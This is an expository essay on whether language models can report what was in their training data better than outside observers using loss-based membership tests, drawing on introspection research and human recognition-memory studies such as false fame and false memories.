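# Whether language models have privileged access to their training data beyond familiarity cues

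## What privileged access to training data would mean

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, called its training data. Most developers don't disclose this data, but outsiders may have good reasons to want to know what it contains. An author may suspect that a company trained a model on their book without permission, or a researcher may suspect that questions from a standard test for models leaked into the data and inflated the scores. The easiest way to find out would be to ask the model.

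Suppose a model is asked whether it has read *Moby-Dick* and answers yes. Whether the answer is true depends on whether the novel was in its training data. Anyone can check this for OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes the training corpus. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) found that a sentence from the middle of the novel occurs about a hundred times in that corpus.

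A model that said yes when asked whether it was trained on any famous novel would be right about *Moby-Dick*, even if its answer didn't depend on what was in its training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) treats accuracy and grounding as separate requirements. A self-report is grounded only if it depends causally on what it describes, so that a different state of affairs would have produced a different report. Lindsey's example of an accurate but ungrounded report is a model that calls itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. By this standard, a yes about *Moby-Dick* is grounded only if the model would have answered no had the developers deleted every copy of the novel from the training data but left in the reviews, study guides and jokes about it.

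### What training leaves behind

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the network. In each training step, the developers' software runs a batch of text through the network, measures how badly the network predicted it, works out which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction, and makes all the changes at once. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran one official stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a model with roughly a billion weights. The stage has 23,852 steps, each on 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, so a short document shares its step with about two million other tokens.

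This procedure does not record what the documents were. A title, a date or a web address affects the weights only if it occurs in the text, and then in the same way as any other tokens. The weights are also too small to hold a copy of all the documents. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of such estimates at 2 to 4. OLMo 2 1B had already trained on 4 trillion tokens before the stage that Banaei and colleagues re-ran, so at that capacity it could store roughly a thousandth of a bit per token. Models still memorize some passages word for word, but training on an ordinary passage leaves at most a slight change in how well the model predicts it.

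The usual measure of how well a model predicts a text is its loss. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, write $f_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Then

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log f_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\,\text{loss}}.$$

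If a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. The average of these, the loss, is 1.04, and the perplexity is about 2.8. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing each token from 2.8 equally likely options. A text whose tokens each received a probability of 1/10 has a loss of 2.30 and a perplexity of 10.

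Training lowers a model's loss on the texts in its corpus, so a low loss is some evidence that a text was among them. A membership test (called membership inference in the technical literature) uses such evidence to classify texts as members, which were in the training data, or non-members, which were not. The simplest test classifies a text as a member whenever its loss falls below a threshold. This can misclassify non-members, because some text is easy for any competent model to predict. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-2 gave high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100 in order and to "I love you" repeated many times.

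Researchers usually score such tests by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting half. A useless test scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.0.

Another common tool is the probe, a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a text. The probe learns to predict some property from them, such as whether a sentence is cheerful or gloomy. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model can report it, let alone that the model represents it as a fact about itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) remark in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that every judgement of sentiment is a readout of hidden activations, yet nobody considers it introspection.

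The other tool is fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In *Looking Inward*, for instance, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used 30,000 questions about how a model would respond to some prompt, each paired with the correct answer.

### Which claim the model is making

"I have read it" could mean that this exact text was in the corpus, but that still requires deciding what counts as the same text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) fixes a length, a measure of difference and a tolerance, and counts a passage as a member if the corpus contains any text of that length within the tolerance. Nik Khah's counts illustrate what happens when the tolerance is zero. Sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of classic novels typically appear tens of times in the OLMo 2 corpus, but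 a 140-word paragraph typically doesn't appear at all, because the copies differ in formatting somewhere along its length. A model that denied having seen the paragraph would be correct under exact matching, but wrong by any sensible standard.

A looser claim is that the training data covered the work, or its subject, in some form. Summaries and quotations are enough to make this true, so it is much easier to get right, but it is easy to mistake for the stricter claim. Banaei and colleagues measured the difference. They paired similar documents, randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data, and compared the resulting model with the official run, which had included neither. For papers from arXiv, an archive of scientific preprints, a single exposure made a paper's tokens about 2 per cent more probable on average than those of its held-out partner. But held-out arXiv papers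 also became about 4 per cent easier to predict, because the model had trained on other papers of the same kind. An answer based on ease of prediction would therefore have reflected the genre more than the specific paper.

The most demanding claim is about when or from what source the model learned something, such as that a fact came from a particular newspaper or arrived late in training. Psychologists draw a related distinction in people between mere familiarity and recollecting the earlier encounter. Questions about time and source have definite answers, at least for open models. A published random seed fixes the order of OLMo 2's data, so Banaei and colleagues could reconstruct which chunk the model saw at every position of the training stage. It is less clear what an informed answer would draw on, because training attaches no date to what the model learns. If the text included its source's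 name, the model may simply have learned to associate the name with the fact.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A model could identify very accurately which subjects its corpus covered and still be unable to determine whether a given paragraph was in it.

### Naming the observer

The phrase "privileged access" comes from the philosophy of mind. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, explain it with hunger: you know you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it from your face, your words or a measurement. Similarly, a language model has privileged access to something about itself if it can report it more reliably than a specified outside observer could with the same amount of computation or less. The choice of observer matters because outside observers of a language model differ greatly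 in what they can see.

| What the observer has | What the observer can do about "was this text in the training data?" |
|---|---|
| The text alone | Guess from its fame, date, style and subject |
| The model's written outputs | Ask for continuations and compare them with the real text |
| Token probabilities | Compute the text's loss and perplexity |
| Probabilities and a reference model | Correct for how easy the text is for a model that did not train on it |
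| Activations | Train a probe on texts whose membership is known |
| Weights | All of the above that need only the model, plus fine-tuning copies of it |
| The corpus | Look the text up |

AI auditors divide the same range of access more coarsely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (a limited view of the internals), white-box access (everything inside the model) and "outside-the-box" access (including documentation and training data). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes both token probabilities and activations as grey-box access. That category is too broad for studying membership in the training data, because an observer who can compute a loss from token probabilities has quite different access from one who can train a probe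 on activations.

The weaker observers can do better than their limited access suggests. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that needs only the model's outputs. It gives the model the opening of a text, samples several continuations, and classifies the text as a member if they overlap enough with what really follows. An observer with only the text can also do well on a badly built test set. Nik Khah cites earlier work in which classifiers that used only date or style, with no access to the model, matched published membership tests because the members in those test sets were older than the non-members or written differently.

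Comparing the model with an observer higher in the table can change the result completely. Banaei and colleagues gave several observers the same model and the same documents, each seen once. Tests that used only the model's own probabilities had AUCs within 0.07 of chance. An observer who also had the model from the official run, which was identical except for the inserted documents, reached 0.767. No real outsider has such a model, but a reference model trained on the same data in a different order recovered 92 per cent of its advantage over chance. If the tested model's own answers about these documents had reached an AUC of 0.65, it would have done better than an observer who could only compute its loss, but worse than one with a good reference model. Whether its access counts as privileged therefore depends on which observer it is compared with.

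Published standards differ on this point. Aoki and colleagues define "strict" privileged access against an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts. Singh and colleagues require that the task not be solvable from cues in the input, and they check this by training classifiers on the input alone. A model that somehow registered how easily it was predicting a passage, and said yes when prediction was easy, might satisfy either standard. It would have no advantage over an observer with token probabilities, who can measure the same thing more precisely. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reviews how introspection experiments have set up this comparison and finds little consistency. In some the observer reads the model's input, in another it is the same model answering in the third person, and in only one does an independent observer read the model's visible output. Positive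 results from such different comparisons cannot simply be combined.

### Three definitions of introspection

Writers on language models have proposed several definitions of introspection, and the same answer can pass one and fail another.

Binder and colleagues compare two models. A model M1 knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly, and a stronger model M2, which has M1's training data and faces the same question, does not. That the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 fails, since plenty of models can work it out. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" is a closer case. If M1's training data were full of corrections to its sums, M2 could draw the same conclusion from them; if not, M1 may have found it out by introspection. (In their experiments M2 got examples of M1's behaviour in place of the full corpus.)

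This definition cannot apply unchanged to claims about training data, because an M2 that can search M1's corpus can always determine whether a text such as *Moby-Dick* is in it. No true claim about membership could then count as introspective, however M1 arrived at it. Training M2 on the corpus without letting it search does not solve the problem, because M2 would then have had the same exposure as M1 and could answer from its own. A workable version has to withhold the corpus from M2. One could train both models on the same sample of texts, labeled "member of M1's data" or "non-member", and see which does better on new texts. Lindsey objects to the definition on other grounds, arguing that it counts as introspective whatever a model could infer from reading its own outputs, and that it concerns facts about a model when introspection ought to concern the model's present states.

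The second objection raises a problem for the whole subject, because training on a text is an event in the model's past, not a current state of the model. The model could have access only to a present trace of that event, and would still have to infer from the trace that the event took place.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a more generous definition, which they call "lightweight". A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. They reject an account by Gemini, Google's model, of how it composed a poem about elephants, partly because it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which imitates how human poets talk. They accept a case in which Gemini wrote a sentence and then judged from its style whether its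 sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, was high or low. This meets the causal requirement because the temperature influenced the sentence on which Gemini based its judgment.

On this view, many claims about training data would qualify. Exposure to a text makes it easy for the model to predict, and that ease leads the model to say yes when asked whether it has seen the text. This causal chain is as good as the one for temperature, but any outsider with access to the probabilities could make the same inference.

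Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, attack the lightweight definition at this spot. Imagine that an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and, when the person wakes, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The person reads it and answers correctly. The answer is accurate and the causal link from the body to the report is intact, yet nobody would call it introspection, since anyone in the room could have read the same thermometer. They propose instead that introspection is a process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process of equal or lower computational cost open to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. (When they tested models on temperature in this way, self-knowledge gave no advantage.)

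Of the three, this is the most useful for training data, and its qualifications matter. Computing the loss of a text takes one pass through the network, no more than the model spends on reading the question, so a model with privileged access should do better than the loss test. It should also do better than a comparison with an ordinary file compressor, which Carlini and colleagues used to gauge how predictable a text is in general with almost no computation. Retraining a reference model requires a whole stage of training and exceeds the limit. Looking the text up in an indexed corpus took only about thirty milliseconds per query in Nik Khah's study, so under a limit on computation alone, someone who holds the corpus would always do better than the model. The phrase about special knowledge excludes the corpus holder from the comparison.

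Even if a model beat the permitted rivals, Singh and colleagues would not count that alone as introspection, because they regard privileged access as necessary but not sufficient. They also want evidence that the model represents its own states as such, because a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity crossed a threshold could be perfectly reliable without monitoring anything. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Whether it extends to training data is a narrower question than whether models introspect, and researchers can test it without settling the broader one.

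### Holding the cues fixed

A familiarity cue is any sign of past exposure that doesn't require memory of the encounter, such as low loss, fluent wording, a famous source or a well-covered topic. Testing for privileged access means checking whether a model's claims still predict which texts were in its training data among texts matched on these cues.

Almost any result can look like memory if there are no non-members (passages from outside the training data) to compare against. Cooper and colleagues demonstrate this with a deliberately absurd test that asks a model to repeat a passage and counts each perfect repetition as proof that the model had memorised it. OLMo 2 32B Instruct had a high success rate on 3,000 passages from its training data, but it had the same rate on 3,000 comparable passages from outside it.

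A test that includes texts from outside the training data still can't show privileged access if those texts differ from the training texts in how familiar they look. In an invented example, someone shows a model 100 texts from its training data and 100 others, and asks whether it has seen each one. Loss is low for 80 of the seen texts and 20 of the unseen texts. The model says yes to 90 per cent of low-loss texts and 20 per cent of high-loss texts, whether or not it has seen them.

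| Invented example | Seen texts | Model says yes | Unseen texts | Model says yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| High loss | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 76 (76%) | 100 | 34 (34%) |

In the bottom row, the model says yes to 76 per cent of the texts it has seen and 34 per cent of those it has not, an AUC of 0.71. Within each loss group, the gap is zero and the AUC is 0.5. The model's answers are therefore real evidence of membership, but all of that evidence comes from the loss. An outsider would do better using the loss alone, since calling every low-loss text "seen" would correctly label 80 of the seen texts and mislabel only 20 of the unseen ones.

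If the invented numbers were instead 95 per cent yes answers for seen texts and 70 per cent for unseen texts in the low-loss group, and 40 and 15 per cent in the high-loss group, the gap would be 25 points in both groups. Loss could not explain that gap, at least when texts are sorted only into low and high. Other cues still might, since the seen texts could be more famous, or come from sources that any reader would expect to find in a corpus. Finer differences in loss might also explain it, because the seen texts in the low-loss group may have lower losses than the unseen ones, and a model that responded to this difference would show a gap from loss alone. A serious version of the test would match seen and unseen texts closely, and on more than one cue.

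It also matters when documents are matched. Banaei and colleagues paired documents by how hard they were for the model before it was trained on either. Training on one document from each pair then lowered its loss, and the design does not correct for that drop. If a model's answers favoured the documents used in training, they would reflect exposure and not just how easy the documents were to begin with, which is more than most test sets can establish. But the answers might still depend entirely on the drop in loss, which an outsider can measure. Ruling that out requires comparing documents whose losses are also equal after training. Asking the model would add something to measuring its loss only if its answers still favoured the documents used in training in this second comparison.

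## How people judge whether they have seen something before

Psychologists face the same problem when they study recognition in people. In a typical experiment, they show someone a list of words, wait a while, then present a mix of listed and new words and ask which ones were on the list. Someone who correctly says yes to "anchor" may remember seeing it, or may say yes only because the word is easy to read. Experimenters can make a word easier to read without putting it on the list, so they can measure how many yes answers come from ease alone.

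### Two processes or one signal

*Recognizing* (Mandler, 1980) gives an example that became standard. You see a man on a bus and are sure you have seen him before, but you can't place him. You try possible settings, such as work or television, until you realise that he is the butcher from the supermarket. Mandler explains this with two separate processes. Familiarity is the bare sense of having met the man, and recollection, as psychologists now call it, brings back where and when. By the time *The Nature of Recollection and Familiarity* (Yonelinas, 2002) reviewed thirty years of research, several competing models shared this division.

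"Familiarity" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell (2022), in *Recognition Memory*, use it to mean knowing that you have met a particular dog before, as opposed to recognising that an animal is a dog. A language model's knowledge of a subject differs from its exposure to a particular text in the same way.

The rival view is that people have a single memory signal that varies in strength, and that "recollection" is just a name for its upper end. Yonelinas and colleagues cite *The role of the human hippocampus in familiarity-based and recollection-based recognition memory* (Wixted and Squire, 2010) among the works that favour this view, but they reject it. Their main argument is that a single signal can't easily explain why different conditions harm different kinds of recognition. When people have to answer very quickly, their memory for how items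 were paired or where they appeared suffers more than their memory for the items themselves. Over short delays the opposite happens, and memory for single items fades faster.

Both camps can describe a yes/no judgement with a picture from signal-detection theory. Each test word produces a memory signal of some strength. Listed words tend to produce a stronger signal than new ones, but the ranges overlap, so the person has to set a threshold and say yes to whatever exceeds it. A yes to a listed word is a hit, and a yes to a new word is a false alarm. In the simplest version, the strengths follow a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of word. If new words have an average strength of 0 and listed words an average of $d'$, and the threshold is $c$, then

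$$\text{hit rate} = \Phi(d' - c), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \Phi(-c), \qquad d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, although the person's memory is no better than before.

Two groups can have different values of $d'$ even if they remember equally well, because the formula assumes that the strengths of listed and new words have equal spreads, and experiments usually find that those of listed words vary more. In an example from Yonelinas and colleagues, one group has 78 per cent hits and 35 per cent false alarms, which gives a $d'$ of 1.16, and another has 60 and 10, which gives 1.53. If the spread for listed words is about 1.7 times as large as for new ones, a single curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate passes through both pairs, and the groups may differ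 only in how cautious they are. One pair of rates per group isn't enough to tell whether their memory differs too. Yonelinas and colleagues recommend asking people how confident they are, which gives hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds, and plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates. The AUC of a membership test is the area under a curve of this kind.

The two camps can also disagree about why listed words vary more. If people recollect some of the words, they will say yes to those with high confidence and almost never make a false alarm, which raises the strict end of the curve. A defender of the single signal can answer that studying the list strengthens some words more than others.

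The dispute matters for detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data. The loss test classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, so it relies on a single strength signal. If the model also had something like recollection, its own answer about whether it had seen the text could be more accurate than the loss test.

### When ease passes for memory

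Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, set up a task in which familiarity and recollection lead to opposite answers. Forty students read aloud a list of non-famous names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Half of them also listened for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits as they read. The experimenters then told everyone that all the names they had read were non-famous, and asked them to pick out the famous names from a longer list that mixed names they had read with new non-famous names and mildly famous ones. A student who recollected reading "Sebastian Weisdorf" could be certain that he wasn't famous, while one who found the name familiar without knowing why would be inclined to say that he was.

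| Attention while reading | New non-famous names called famous | Previously read names called famous | Previously read names recognised on a later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 31% | 19% | 63% |
| Divided | 17% | 27% | 30% |

Students who had read with full attention could use their recollection to reject the old names. The distracted students couldn't, and they called the old names famous more often than the new ones. Distraction seems to have left familiarity unchanged. Jacoby and colleagues estimated from the recognition scores that having read a name they later failed to recognise made students in both groups more likely to call it famous, by 20 percentage points. In another experiment the students read the names with full attention and had to listen for digits only while judging fame. They called 28 per cent of the old names famous, against 14 per cent of the new ones. Jacoby and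 colleagues also report that a longer delay acted much like distraction. Literary Hub's *All Publicity is Good Publicity* describes a companion study that compared students' judgements straight after reading the list, when they knew that Weisdorf wasn't famous, with their judgements a day later.

Sebastian Weisdorf's false fame came from a real encounter with his name. According to Whittlesea (1993), in *Illusions of Familiarity*, people can also feel that something is familiar without having encountered it before, if they process it fluently. Putting a test word at the end of a sentence that predicts it can produce such fluency. Wolk, Schacter and colleagues (2004), in *An electrophysiological investigation of the relationship between conceptual fluency and familiarity*, used materials adapted from Whittlesea's work with Williams. Harvard students counted the letter "e" in each of 120 words,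 which left them with a poor memory of the words, and then judged 240 words, half of them old. Some words followed a sentence that predicted them, as "The stormy seas tossed the" predicts "boat". Others followed a sentence that merely allowed them, such as one about a woman who saved up her money and bought something.

The students said "old" to 53 per cent of the predictable words and 44 per cent of the others. They said it to 56 per cent of the words they had studied and 41 per cent of those they had not, which is only a somewhat larger difference. Predictability raised the rate by about the same amount for studied and unstudied words, so it made the students say "old" more often without making them more accurate. The sentences changed how probable the last word was given the words before it, so the students' answers depended partly on the same quantity that a language model's loss measures.

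Wolk and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Predictable words produced a weaker response between 300 and 550 milliseconds after they appeared. Researchers associate this response with the effort of fitting a word into its context, and it didn't differ between words that students went on to call old and those they called new. A difference appeared only after about 1,200 milliseconds, towards the front of the head and only for predictable words. It was larger in students whose answers depended less on predictability (the correlation was −0.78 at one electrode, among 15 students). Wolk and colleagues suggest that people first register how easy a word is to process and then decide whether to attribute that ease to memory.

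That second step can be correct. Mantonakis, Bernstein and Loftus explain in *Attributions of Fluency* that past experience does make things easier to process, so treating ease as a sign of the past is a sensible rule. It misleads people when the ease has another cause that they don't notice, and the illusion goes away if they do notice. Ease seems to feel like memory only when it is surprisingly high compared with what the person expected. A membership test that uses a reference model makes the same kind of correction, by subtracting the ease that a text would have had even if the model had not been trained on it. Using raw loss without this correction is like taking every fluent sentence for a remembered one.

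Related words can mislead people even more than fluent ones. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) revived James Deese's 1959 procedure. They read out lists of words such as "bed", "rest", "awake" and "tired", all associated with a word missing from the list, in this case "sleep". In their first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of twelve words and tried to recall each one. They wrote down the missing word for 40 per cent of the lists. On a later recognition test, the students said they had heard 86 per cent of the words on the lists, 84 per cent of the missing words and 2 per cent of unrelated words. More than half the time, they were sure that the missing word had been on the list.

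In their second experiment, they asked 30 students what these errors felt like. For each word the students called old, they had to say whether they "remembered" hearing it, perhaps with a detail of the speaker's voice or a neighbouring word, or merely "knew" that it had occurred. After lists that they had already tried to recall, the students accepted 81 per cent of the missing words and claimed to remember hearing 72 per cent of those. The share was the same for accepted words that really had been on those lists. When the students hadn't heard the matching lists, they accepted only 16 per cent of the same missing words, so the words were not just easy to accept. *Creating False Memories of Words With or Without Recognition of List Items* reports that the illusion occurred even when each list word appeared for 20 milliseconds, so it doesn't need careful listening or reading.

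Asking people for details is not enough to tell recollection from familiarity, though false fame might suggest it is. The word lists show that people can sincerely report details of an event that never took place. A language model's account of where it read something deserves at least as much suspicion, because models learn from many human descriptions of remembering and could produce a similar one whether or not the text was in the training data.

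### Where a memory came from

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay proposed a general account of such errors in *Source Monitoring* (1993). They proposed that people infer a memory's source from its qualities, usually quickly and without noticing, rather than from a label stored with the memory. Memories of things seen or heard tend to include sights, sounds, a place and a time, while memories of things imagined tend to include more of the effort of imagining them. When the quick judgement fails, people can reason more slowly. For example, someone might realise that they can't have heard a story from a colleague because they already knew it when the two met.

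The framework explains why people can remember a fact but forget the occasion on which they learned it, which is called source amnesia. Some brain injuries cause severe forms, but everyone has mild ones. For example, few people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia can say when they found out. Jacoby and colleagues describe a related result by Huppert and Piercy (1978) with patients who had Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. The patients did better than chance at judging which items they had seen recently, but they tended to call frequent items recent and recent items frequent. They seem to have used a single memory strength to judge both recency and frequency. A language model that has only strength to rely on should make the same mistake and report that a text with hundreds of copies in the corpus appeared late in training.

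Unconscious plagiarism is the opposite error, in which a person remembers something but takes it for a new idea. In 1976 a US court ruled that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the tune of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". The tune must have come to Harrison easily, and someone who is composing can readily attribute that ease to their own invention. In a memory test, the same ease might have felt like recognition.

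A language model, too, has to infer the source from content, because training leaves no separate record of it. It could do this well, since an article full of cricket scores and British spelling, for example, probably didn't come from a Texan newspaper. But anyone who reads the article can make the same inference, so a correct answer isn't evidence of memory unless the experimenter has removed such clues.

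### Separating recollection from familiarity

In 1991, Jacoby published the process-dissociation procedure, which uses the logic of the false-fame study to measure recollection and familiarity. Yonelinas (2001) explains that a person who recollects an item should be able to say which of two sources it came from. Familiarity can distinguish old items from new ones, but not two equally familiar sources.

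Suppose that people read one list of words and then hear another. In the inclusion test they should say yes to a word from either list. In the exclusion test they should say yes only to words from the second list. Now consider the words from the first list. Let $R$ be the probability that a person recollects such a word, and $F$ the probability that it feels familiar enough for a yes when the person doesn't recollect it. In the inclusion test both lead to a yes. In the exclusion test recollection leads to a no, so a yes can only be a mistake due to familiarity:

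$$\text{Inclusion} = R + (1-R)F, \qquad \text{Exclusion} = (1-R)F.$$

Subtracting the exclusion rate from the inclusion rate gives $R$, and dividing the exclusion rate by $1-R$ gives $F$. If people say yes to 80 per cent of the first-list words under inclusion and to 30 per cent under exclusion, then $R = 0.80 - 0.30 = 0.50$ and $F = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60$. They recollect half of the words and find 60 per cent of the rest familiar enough to accept.

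This calculation assumes that recollection and familiarity are independent, and that familiarity works the same way under both instructions. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* reports an experiment in which the estimate of familiarity changed with the mixture of items on the test and with divided attention, although familiarity is supposed to be automatic. The estimates are therefore best treated as rough.

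An exclusion task for a language model could use two sets of invented articles, each assigned to a different made-up newspaper. The experimenter would fine-tune the model on both sets in mixed order, with the newspaper's name above each article, and then test it on the articles without the names. The inclusion instruction would tell the model to say yes to any article from the fine-tuning data, and the exclusion instruction would tell it to say yes only to those from the second newspaper. If the two sets matched in style, subject and loss after training, the model could not use low loss to exclude the first newspaper's articles.

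The experimenter would also have to check whether the instructions change the model's threshold for answering yes. Suppose a model relies purely on loss and answers yes to 70 per cent of the first newspaper's articles under inclusion. If the stricter wording of the exclusion instruction merely raises the model's threshold, the rate might drop to 40 per cent. The equations would then give $R = 0.30$, although the model can't tell the newspapers apart at all. People's thresholds can shift too. In the false-fame study, the distracted students called fewer of the new names famous, whether or not the names belonged to famous people, probably to avoid being misled. The experimenter can detect such a shift by measuring the yes rate for the second newspaper's articles as well. If that rate also drops to 40 per cent, the higher threshold explains the whole drop.

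Even a real success would not settle whether the model has privileged access. An outsider with token probabilities could put each newspaper's name above an article and see which one lowered the loss more. To show privileged access, the model would also have to identify the newspaper more accurately than this method does.

In a second kind of exclusion task, people write a response instead of answering yes or no. Debner and Jacoby (1994), in *Unconscious Perception*, applied process dissociation to a task in which people briefly see a word and then complete a word from its first few letters. Under exclusion, they must use any word except the one they saw, so writing that word shows that it influenced them without their noticing. One could give a model the opening of a passage and ask for any continuation except the real one. But a model might pass by avoiding its most probable words, so the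 test would need comparison passages from outside the training data whose real continuations were just as predictable.

### Language models in memory experiments

The first experiments to borrow directly from this tradition tested what language models remember from their training data. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) trained 19 models, with between 125 million and 13 billion weights, on 600 sentences from recent blog posts. Each trial paired a studied sentence with a new one from the same blogs, and Orhan counted it as correct recognition if the studied sentence had the lower loss. After a single exposure, almost all the models scored very high, well above the people in a similar experiment by Roger Shepard in 1967.

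Orhan made the task harder by replacing the new sentence with a paraphrase of the studied one, or with a copy in which one word was swapped for a synonym ("duty" for "obligation"). Accuracy fell slightly but remained very high. Another language model wrote the altered sentences, so they may have been harder or easier to predict from the start, and these results need a comparison with the untrained model. A different version more convincingly rules out initial predictability as the explanation. The models studied strings of random words, and the new items were ordinary English sentences, which are far easier for any language model to predict. After one exposure, the random strings nevertheless had the lower loss.

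Orhan measured recognition by comparing two losses, as an outside observer with token probabilities could, without asking the models anything. The conditions also favored memory. Orhan searched for the learning rates and batch sizes that produced the best memory and tested the models straight after they trained on the sentences. In contrast, loss-based tests were close to chance on documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted once into a normal training stage. When Orhan continued training on news articles, the best model's ability to complete the studied sentences dropped steeply within ten updates, though it could still complete some of them after 100,000. Recognition by loss declined much less.

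More recent experiments do ask the model, but about a list in its prompt. In *Memory GAPS*, Chauvet (2024) gave a version of Mistral 7B a list of 48 words and asked whether particular words were on it. When the list and the question were in the same prompt, the model made no mistakes. When the list came at the start of a chat and the questions came later, it said yes to 46 per cent of the listed words and to between 41 and 50 per cent of the others, no better than guessing. In Endel Tulving's original test, people accepted 71 per cent of the listed words after a delay and at most 20 per cent of the others. When the model was asked in the chat which word came first, second and so on, it gave words from another list, in one run a list of edible fruits.

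Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the Roediger and McDermott lists. It accepted every listed word, 5 per cent of the unlisted words and 11 per cent of the missing associates. Cao and colleagues regard this as a human-like false memory, but 11 per cent is far below the 84 per cent in Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, and two smaller open models rejected every missing associate. Another test in the paper, with pairs of invented objects and places, is better evidence of something like familiarity, because GPT-4.1 increasingly treated familiar parts as evidence that it had seen the combination. When each object occurred with only one place, it wrongly accepted 17 per cent of the pairs that combined a listed object with the wrong listed place. This rose to 53 per cent when each object occurred with twenty places,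 although the model still recognised at least 97 per cent of the true pairs.

None of this tests memory of training. A transformer processes each token by comparing it with earlier tokens in its input and drawing information from those that match, a step called attention. This lets the model in effect reread a list that is still in its input. It can't do this with its training documents, which aren't in the input when someone asks about them. A model that does well with lists in its prompt may therefore have no memory of its training data. Poor performance, like Mistral's in the chat, may only reflect difficulty searching a long conversation.

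The comparison with people has other limits. Someone who reads a word list can later recollect the room, the time, or a thought they had about a word. A training step adjusts weights without storing an episode of reading, though activations may carry partial traces of when in training a model learned something. People also feel fluency, or at least act on it. Researchers compute a language model's loss from its output, and the standard design doesn't feed that loss back to the model. The network might compute something similar internally, and experiments on whether models can tell their own intended output from inserted words bear on this. But researchers can't assume that a model has even the familiarity signal that people have just because they can measure one from outside.

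### Remembering without knowing it

In *Remembering* (1966), the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued that a person remembers an event only if their experience of it left a lasting state in them that later helps to produce an accurate representation of the event. They imagine a man who has an accident, describes it to a friend, and then loses all memory of it. If the friend later tells him the story and he repeats it, his account is accurate and the accident is among its causes. He still isn't remembering, because the story reached him through the friend rather than through a state that the experience left in him.

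Martin and Deutscher's best-known example is a painter who sets out to paint an imaginary farmyard. His parents recognise it, down to the details, as a real one that he saw as a child. The painter sincerely believes that he made it up, but they conclude that he is remembering it. On this view, a person can remember something without knowing that they remember it.

A language model could be in the painter's position if it wrote out a page of a novel word for word and then denied having seen the book. The page would be good evidence of exposure, and the denial would show only that whatever produced the page had no influence on the answer. A model that said it had seen the novel because it had trained on study guides would be more like the man who heard about his accident from a friend. Its answer would be true, and the novel would be an indirect cause of it, but the answer wouldn't depend on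 a trace left by the novel itself.

Low loss does not distinguish between these two routes, since a model can predict a text more easily after training on the text itself or, as with the arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues studied, on others like it.

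## What trained weights can reveal about the texts behind them

A model retains nothing from its training except the weights. They limit what information about the training data is available, both to the model and to an outsider who studies the model.

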